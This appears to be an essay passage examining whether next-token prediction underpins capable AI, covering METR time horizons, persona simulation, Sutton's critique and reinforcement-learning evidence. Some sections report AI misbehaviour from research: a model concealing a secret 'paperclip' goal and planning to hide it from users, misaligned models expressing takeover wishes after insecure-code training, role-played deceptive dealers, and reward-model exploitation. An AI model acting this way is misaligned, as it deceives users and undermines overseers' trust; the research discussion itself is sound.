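If accumulated errors or self-delusion were crippling in practice, models should fail at long tasks in which each step builds on the last. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model itself usually takes several times less, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

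| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Astra comes from METR's latest update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The doubling time in the update is about 3.6 months, compared with seven months in the original paper.

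If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about fortyfold in 20 months. Under LeCun's formula, the rate of unrecovered errors per hour of human work must therefore have fallen to about a fortieth of what it was. These models still generate one token at a time, so *e* isn't fixed by autoregressive generation, and so far developers have reduced it about as fast as they have lengthened the tasks.

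The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, and says that figures for how long people take on long tasks are more often guesses. METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

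Real work seems to be considerably harder than METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they receive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which tests scored mechanically as pass or fail tend to leave out. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

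### Whether failures build up during a task

LeCun's formula also predicts how success falls as tasks get longer, and for a while METR's data seemed to fit it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human work, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, explained the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this assumption, a model with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. A model that succeeds 50% of the time on 70-minute tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about one minute. Ord thought this suggested that long tasks are made of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

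He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord describes an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allowed the failure rate to change during a task:

success at length t = 0.5 to the power (t/h)ᵏ

where *h* is the 50% horizon. If *k* = 1, the failure rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of one hour, these values give the following success rates.

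| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical model (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A natural reading is that agents do recover from errors, though not as well as people. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that these curves can't support any such conclusion. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a constant failure rate that halves success every hour, and half are easy, with a rate that halves it every four hours. Overall success is 28% at four hours and 13% at eight. The first four hours eliminate 72% of attempts and the next four only 55% of those left, so the failure rate appears to fall. In fact it never changes within a task, and the long-task successes simply come more and more from the easy half. (Ord had mentioned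 this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated runs of each task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the failure rate falls during a task, two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours, or shorter than two hours if the rate rises. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. Results for the five leading models in METR's original release suggested a rising rate, but the result in the newer release depends on how METR obtained the human times.

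A rising rate would count against error correction, but Zhao offers another explanation, that human time may be only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model. METR's repeated tests fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from tasks that a model can't do at all, and relatively little from accumulated random errors.

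We can't tell from the curves alone whether agents fix their mistakes or make fewer of them. But METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, and an agent can hardly finish such a task without noticing that something has failed and trying something else. The harness helps the agent notice failures by running its code and returning the result. This also protects against self-delusion, because a crash is very strong evidence that the program doesn't work, while an empty lever was only weak evidence that the choice was bad.

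These results don't show that next-token prediction taught the models to recover. Developers also trained the recent models with reinforcement learning, which exposes a model to its own mistakes. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data from early 2026, links the recent acceleration to spending on this kind of training. The long horizons therefore support the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient as a foundation, but they are much weaker evidence of what a base model could do. Ord points out that computers could score all of METR's original tasks automatically, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of this kind. METR's latest update includes work that needs more judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models, and its staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue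 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

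## Whether predicting text can produce goals and agency

A system that has learned how its world works still needs a goal, which next-token training doesn't supply. But much human text describes people who want things, and a model can hardly predict what they will do next without some representation of what they want.

Whether a text-predicting model counts as an agent depends on the definition, and a useful definition should be testable. An agent selects actions for their effects, so it chooses differently if the effects change. It tries another way when one is blocked, and it changes course when its goal changes, even if the facts stay the same. If a program that looks for a cheap way to get to Paris is an agent, it switches to the train when air fares rise, phones the operator when the website is down, and picks a different ticket when the traveller starts to care about speed. A thermostat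 responds when someone turns the dial, but it can't find another way to warm the room if the boiler breaks. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and a system can have it without being conscious.

### Inferring the writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model can represent agents even if the model as a whole isn't one. People write with certain beliefs and in order to bring something about. The model receives only the text, but it can predict the text better if it works out what kind of person probably wrote it:

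P(next token | text so far) = sum over possible writers of P(writer | text so far) × P(next token | writer, text so far)

A "writer" here means a set of beliefs and aims rather than a named person. The network doesn't have to compute this sum explicitly, but a network that behaves as if it did will have a lower loss than one that ignores the writer.

Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labelling the authors. A linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token.

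If each proposition is one token, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, that is about as well as anyone could do. An author who believes everything picks five propositions in a row from the same set with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, and then looks just like an author who believes only that set. Since a third of the authors believe everything, even an ideal guesser is wrong 1/48 of the time, about 2%.

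Andreas could also control which beliefs the network's output expressed. When he set its starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of the output matched that type's beliefs. But the network has no consistent view of its own, and it generates articles that contradict each other.

Experiments have found parts of this in real models. In the network that OpenAI trained on Amazon reviews, fixing the mood-tracking neuron at its highest or lowest value determined whether the output was praise or complaints. When Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas edited a model's representation of a beaker from full to empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were true with a standard prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to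 a careful Professor Smith, and fewer than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the difference came from the kind of person whose answers the models were predicting.

Andreas calls these "narrow slices" of belief and desire, and the models are now very old. But the results show that training on text alone can produce representations of people's aims that affect what a model writes.

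### How a prompt selects a character

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern both rocks and creatures with goals, and they apply in the same way whatever the creatures want. Similarly, a base model can generate a villain and the people who stop him in the same scene. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. A good enough predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limits of its own ability.

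*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer gets a particular character out of a base model. The developer starts the conversation with hidden text that introduces a dialogue, describes one of the speakers (as knowledgeable and polite, for example) and gives sample exchanges. The model then continues with what such a speaker would probably say. The user's messages also become part of the text, so the user can move the character far from the one the developer intended.

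The selection works like any other inference from evidence. Suppose a text introduces a car dealer, and 10% of the dealers in similar texts are crooks. The dealer then remarks that the car's only previous owner was a nun who never left second gear. If half of crooks would say something like this and only 1% of honest dealers would, then

P(crook | remark) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

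From here on, the model assigns most of its probability to what a crook would say, whether the user typed the remark or the model generated it. In the two-box example, treating its own output as evidence made the model wrong about the prize, but here it keeps the character consistent.

A detail that the text leaves open may also be undecided in the model. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with each other, then names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A model that writes hidden notes can avoid this by recording an object at the start. Similarly, a short prompt leaves open many characters the model could play, and each further line rules some of them out.

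Once a text has established a character, that character's goals can shape the model's output. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself, so he writes a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. The model had to produce an action that serves David's goal and makes sense given that Linda doesn't know about it.

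Shanahan and colleagues give a more demanding example, in which a dishonest car dealer has two possible buyers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, a model has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage, and change the lie if either buyer turns out to know more. The model is then selecting actions for their effects, even though it is only predicting what such a dealer would say. If it can also send email or use a bank account, the buyers can lose real money.

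Prediction can produce behaviour that meets the definition of agency, but that behaviour may not last, because a character's goal affects the output only as long as the text makes that goal likely. The character also overcomes obstacles only as well as such a character would in writing. Ambitious villains in stories often fail through arrogance, so a good predictor will often make them fail that way too, even if it could have generated a plan that works.

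### Whether there is an agent behind the character

Some people suspect that the network itself is an agent whose goal is to predict text or play roles. *Simulators* argues that such an agent should steer conversations towards text that is easier to predict, try to improve its predictions, and resist being switched off. The essay reports no sign of this in the models of 2022, and next-token training gives little reason to expect it. Under teacher forcing, a model's outputs never affect what it has to predict next, so training can't reward it for influencing anything.

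This is a good argument about incentives, though a network could still acquire a goal by accident. The argument also applies only to base models. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account in the same way and say that after reinforcement learning the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think it mostly survives. On their account, the base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their best evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests. These models also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, which fits the account because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same code no longer had this effect when the requests in the training data explicitly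 asked for insecure code, because writing it was then a sign of following instructions.

Researchers have also found internal features that are active when a model processes text by sarcastic or secretive people. Switching on these features makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. Anthropic calls patterns of activity that control a model's character traits "persona vectors".

A user asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and researchers started its private reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", then wrote a plan to hide this from the user. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and conclude that the model was supplying a secret goal that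 an AI character might plausibly have.

They leave open how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network has its own purposes and plays the Assistant only when this serves them. People in the field call this a masked shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. At the other extreme, the network is something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant and has no purposes at all.

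### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, thinks large language models are the wrong place to start. He explained why in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel.

In Sutton's view, a world model predicts what will happen, while a language model predicts what a person would say. He also holds that intelligence requires a goal, and likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". The right action is the one that helps achieve the goal, so a system that has one can act, observe the result and adjust. Without a goal, no reply is better than any other, and the system can't learn from a conversation. Sutton therefore rejects the idea that imitation gives a model a good prior, or starting point, for learning from experience later.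 A prior is an initial belief about the truth, and he says that language models have no truth for such a belief to be about.

Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if you ask it to. Sutton said the model would answer the question, but if the user then said something else, it would not be surprised in any sense that matters, because it would not change. Patel replied that models do change course within a text, for example when they abandon a failing approach to a mathematical problem. He added that next-token prediction is predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response.

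That answer describes a chatbot's own replies, but not most of the text it learned from. A transcript of an argument contains both speakers, and a model trained on it has to predict each one's response to the other. As *Simulators* points out, many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, aren't anyone's choice of action, and predicting them improves the network's model of the world. Reports of experiments include the results. So a base model's beliefs can be true or false, and it can have a useful prior about consequences, even though it learned this second-hand. Sutton's argument is stronger for models in use, because nothing scores the model's expectations about the user, and its weights stay fixed.

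He is also right that next-token prediction isn't a goal as defined above, because a guess that changes nothing can't be an action selected for its effects. Patel suggested that it was a goal, and later compared early training to reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses a token and finds out whether it was right, but the same objection applies to that comparison.

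Patel's strongest example was AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He said such a system surely has the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that it can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case. Its rules are already known and only computation remains, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. Sutton therefore conceded that a system built on a language model can have goals, and the remaining dispute is over where its knowledge of its actions' consequences comes from.

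The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks they learn a great deal by imitation, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could reason them all out and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed about seal hunting, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He argued that infants wave their hands about, and nobody gives them examples of which muscles to move.

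In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, who is Sutton's co-founder, made the point about muscles more precise. If he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound because their bodies differ. This is a good reason to doubt that imitation can teach a body to move, but it doesn't apply to writing. A sentence copied from Sutton is the same whoever types it, so human examples are already in the form that a text-generating system needs to produce.

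By the time of that interview, Sutton's position on prior knowledge had become easier to reconcile with Patel's. He said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that his complaint was that researchers who build in human knowledge have historically tended to neglect learning. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel had meanwhile compared training on human data to fossil fuels, an intermediate step that makes the next source of energy possible. Javed accepts any amount of pre-training, provided that the system keeps learning afterwards.

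Sutton and Javed object to systems whose weights never change in use. They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so no training in advance can cover the habits of one client or the wear in one robot's motors. Simply updating a model after every new example damages what it had already learned. They believe that better algorithms can fix this, partly by giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change. But Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms. If he is right, today's base models are not a sufficient foundation, although next-token prediction might still be part of training their successors.

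### Training task and resulting mind

Sutton infers what a model can be from how it learned. In a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against this kind of inference in general by comparing training with evolution. Evolution gave people brains that learn largely by predicting their next sensory input, much as AI companies gave models a method of learning by predicting the next token. Yet someone doing arithmetic doesn't feel as though they are predicting anything.

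His technical example is how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. A separate feature for every possible count would be wasteful, and a single number would be too imprecise. The network instead represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions. It compares this position with the length of the line by rotating one curve against another, a method nobody could have worked out from the loss function.

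The comparison with evolution is weaker when applied to goals. Alexander admits that it mixes two levels, because the outer process selected for reproduction, while next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's learning method. A difference that matters more for agency is that evolution selected creatures by what their behaviour caused, while next-token training selects networks by the probability they give to existing text. An animal that ran from tigers left more descendants than one that merely predicted the pounce, so evolution directly favoured fear, hunger and the ability to act on them. Training rewards a network for representing fear when a character is afraid, but whether the character escapes the tiger has no consequences for the network.

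The brain's predictions are a closer match for next-token training, but they don't show that predicting text can produce goals and agency. A brain predicts sensory input from a body that can be hurt, and the brain's actions affect what it senses next.

Neither evolution nor next-token training specifies the inner workings of what it produces. Alexander gives the example of a monk who vows celibacy even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. If selection can produce a creature that rejects what it was selected for, then nobody can infer from the loss alone whether a model has goals. The monk's drives evolved for other purposes, whereas a base model may have only the drives of the people it has learned to predict.

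### Disputes about words and disputes about behaviour

Much of the argument over whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it plays makes no practical difference. If a chatbot playing a swindler empties someone's bank account, observers may disagree about whether the model wanted the money, only the character did, or nobody wanted anything. If they all expect the same behaviour under every prompt, they differ only in vocabulary. Shanahan and colleagues say that the distinction between acting for oneself and role-playing it "starts to look a little moot" once the actions have real effects. Whether to call next-token prediction a goal is a similar question of wording, since Patel and Sutton agreed that it isn't a goal about the external world.

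If a network has its own purposes behind the Assistant, those purposes should persist when it plays other characters, even ones that have no reason to share them. If it only simulates characters, its apparent goals should change with the prompt. The experiments with insecure code favour simulation, because changing what the code implied about its author changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. But they can't rule out a hidden purpose, because a network good at hiding one might behave the same way.

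An agent that pursues results should also behave differently from one that imitates people pursuing them. The imitator should more often miss the best way around an obstacle when none of those people would think of it or write it down. Reinforcement learning on results should narrow this gap, so the fairest test would compare a base model with the same model after that training.

Sutton's argument leads to the clearest prediction, that a model with fixed weights will stop improving at a job whose details its training didn't cover. Patel can answer that such a model still adapts to its context, and that the software running it can save notes from one day to the next. But those notes have to include everything an employee would learn in months of work, even things nobody at the workplace has put into words.

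## What reinforcement learning adds to a predictor

Next-token training teaches the model to give more probability to tokens that people supply. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the tokens itself, and training makes them more or less likely depending on how well they worked. The two training rules look very similar when written out.

### Two gradients

A gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to adjust a network's parameters so that some quantity rises fastest. For one token of recorded text, next-token training takes a small step along

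∇ log P(recorded token | recorded text before it)

For one token of the model's own answer, the basic policy gradient is

A × ∇ log P(model's own token | prompt and answer so far)

Here the advantage, *A*, measures how much better the whole answer did than the model's usual attempt. The step makes the token more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an action's only effect is to append that token. A language model is already a policy for this process, so developers can apply reinforcement learning to a base model without changing the network. Starting from a random network would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token answers, and the network would almost never produce one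 worth rewarding.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes 16 solutions, four of which end with the right answer, 408. Each of those gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025),

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the four correct solutions and lowers the probability of every token in the other twelve. The full method also limits how much the model can change. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, but every step in a solution gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. If a correct solution contains two errors that cancel out, training reinforces both.

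If only one solution in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to +3.87. If none is correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

Reinforcement learning differs greatly from prediction in how strongly it pushes a model towards the right answer. Let *p* be the probability the model assigns to that answer, and let the logit be the internal score that directly controls how strongly the model favours it. The prediction gradient pushes the logit up by 1 − *p*. The policy gradient, with plain rewards of 0 and 1, pushes it up by *p* × (1 − *p*) on average, because the model has to produce the answer before it can be rewarded.

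| Probability of the right answer | Push from prediction | Average push from reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards helps the model learn from rare successes, but when each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, about 98% of groups of 16 contain none. With next-token prediction, a model learns most from text to which it gave a low probability, but somebody must have written that text. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a written answer, but the model must sometimes succeed by chance.

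### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025, is the best-known demonstration of how far reinforcement learning can go. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped the usual stage of imitating chosen answers, and trained it on mathematics, programming and logic problems that a program could mark. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct final result and to putting the reasoning and answer in the required places, but it did not depend on how the model reasoned.

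The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage, it started using the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

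The result shows that reinforcement learning with a simple reward can turn a base model into a good mathematical reasoner without human demonstrations of reasoning in post-training. But R1-Zero was weak at general writing and open-domain questions, and it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. For the released model, DeepSeek brought back training by imitation and added reward models trained on preferences. It had avoided such reward models for reasoning because a model under heavy training learns to exploit their mistakes.

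### Rare successes in the base model

R1-Zero's scores don't tell us whether reinforcement learning created an ability or brought out one that the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving base models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

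pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time, while a version trained with reinforcement learning solves eight of them 60% of the time and the other two never. With one attempt per problem, the trained version would solve 48% of the problems on average, compared with 5% for the base model. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model would solve practically all ten, but the trained version would still solve only eight.

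Yue and colleagues found roughly this across mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

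With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it could solve, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. The base models solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

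They then looked at a model trained by distillation, which is ordinary next-token training on reasoning written by a stronger model. This model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were given. In this comparison, next-token training extended what a model could do and reinforcement learning didn't. But the stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which owed much of its reasoning to reinforcement learning. As with Malach's theorem, prediction worked well once something else had produced the worked steps.

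### Replies from longer and better training

Yue and colleagues tested particular training recipes and said that more training or better exploration might change the result. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) soon found a case where it did. They adapted an old Flash game, Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They created new puzzles and a new programming notation for it, so the solutions couldn't have been in any model's training data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts.

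Ordinary pass-or-fail rewards didn't work, as expected from the gradient. The researchers instead began with partial credit for each test that a program passed. This got the model to succeed occasionally, but it soon stopped helping, with complete solutions still below 1%. They then switched to pass-or-fail rewards, and the success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps before rising sharply to nearly 100%.

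This is hard to describe as making existing solutions more frequent, unless "existing" includes solutions too rare to appear in any realistic number of attempts. In a related set of tasks, which involved writing programs to simulate bouncing balls, trained models did fairly well on harder cases and on combinations of skills they had practised separately, but much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

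Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used an artificial language in which they could check every step. Its rules replace strings with single letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The researchers trained a small transformer to predict sequences of single steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens the model could write, so it needed shortcuts. One shortcut turns "bae" into "a" in a single step by combining the two rules above.

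On the two hardest sets of problems, the trained model solved some within 16 attempts, while the base model solved none in 1,024. During training, the model first got better at single steps, and only later started combining them and reusing the combinations. The researchers got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, with 16 attempts at each. Before, it had rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. It also used a kind of shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 cases.

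They also compared reinforcement learning with a method that collects the model's own successful answers and trains on them by next-token prediction. This method improved faster at first, then levelled off. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so successful answers could contain invalid steps, and the model learned to predict these along with the valid steps. Reinforcement learning adds more than fresh data from the model itself, because it also uses the failed answers. A bad step that turns up more often in failed answers than in successful ones becomes less likely, even if it sometimes appears in a success.

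The base model still mattered a great deal. Shortcuts developed only if the original training text contained runs of consecutive reductions. When the same reductions appeared about as often but were more scattered, the model did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model provides the ingredients from which RL builds procedures.

### The 2026 evidence against new ability

Other recent work supports Yue and colleagues. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training tends to put a model at risk of no longer solving problems that the base model solves only rarely. A small group of attempts often includes none of the rare successes, and training reinforces other outputs instead. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that, in arithmetic, reinforcement learning changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents reasoning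 errors internally.

In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then tried a mixed method with three rounds. In each round, they identified the problems the model could barely solve, trained it to imitate a stronger model's reasoning on 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. A very small amount of imitation was enough to get the model to the point where it could learn from rewards.

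*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. The researchers first trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some common in the data and others rare, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on the common digits reduced the range of images the network could classify correctly. Practice on the rare digits increased that range at first, but the network slowly forgot the common ones and the gain disappeared. In language models, they found that reinforcement learning usually leaves a model close to its base, and that mixed practice mostly improves performance on problems the model already handles well.

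A model has little existing skill to lose on unfamiliar puzzles like Manufactoria, so new ability from reinforcement learning shows up in its overall score. Base models have already trained on huge amounts of school and competition mathematics, so losses on easier problems can hide gains on harder ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suited the task.

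Reinforcement learning now seems able to train a model to solve problems that its base model fails to solve in a thousand attempts, though with ordinary methods on familiar problems it often doesn't seem to. The distinction between adding new abilities and making existing ones more reliable matters less than it seems when a task has many steps, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a model chooses each one correctly half the time. Its chance of finishing is about one in a quadrillion. If training raises the chance of choosing each step correctly to 95%, the chance of finishing is about 8%. In practice, only the trained model can prove the theorem, even though the base model was already well able to find each step.

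### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think that learning from results should become the main source of a system's knowledge. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that high-quality human data is running out in areas such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation can't reach insights that people don't yet have. Future agents would instead learn from data they generate by acting, over a single stream of experience lasting years. Their rewards would come more from measured effects in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, than from a person's opinion of an answer.

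One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

R1-Zero meets part of this description, since it learned from its own attempts and from whether they were right. But each attempt was a separate exercise, with no lasting consequences for the next problem. Sutton's objection that prediction gives a system no goal is much weaker once there is a reward. His remaining objection, that the system stops learning when people start using it, applies to R1-Zero as much as to a base model.

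### Why good test results may not carry over

Sutskever made the best-known defence of prediction in 2023, but by November 2025 he had become more critical of the whole training recipe. He had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when told about the second, it brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent results on difficult tests.

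Part of Sutskever's explanation is about how developers choose what to train on. In pre-training they use all the text they can get, so they have little to choose. Reinforcement learning needs specific tasks with specific rewards, and companies have teams that build them. Sutskever suspects that these teams take ideas for tasks from the tests they want the next model to do well on. If he is right, a high score on those tests is weaker evidence of how well the model will do other work than it seems to be.

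Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme. Patel suggested that pre-training might amount to another 10,000 hours of practice rather than the second student's talent. Sutskever replied that he didn't think pre-training had a human equivalent.

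More fundamentally, Sutskever thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them specifically for either. He infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better starting knowledge. The inference is reasonable, although mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution did shape, such as spatial reasoning and language.

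He gave no measurements to support his account. It fits the large gap between METR's time horizons and the companies' internal figures for real work. It also fits the bouncing-ball experiments, in which skills carried over to similar problems but not to ones that needed a new idea. Qwen3-4B's use of a shortcut it hadn't practised is a small piece of evidence against his account.

Sutskever also thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient, because a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a score. People have a sense of how well things are going, which the field calls a value function, so a learner driver notices a mistake straight away. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but said that anything they can do is also possible without them, "just more slowly". So he doesn't think they would close the gap in generalisation.

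### Learning during use

Sutskever pictures a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job. On this view, people rely on continual learning and aren't general intelligences in the sense of starting with every skill. Sutton and Silver want much the same kind of learner, but today's models generally keep their weights fixed in use.

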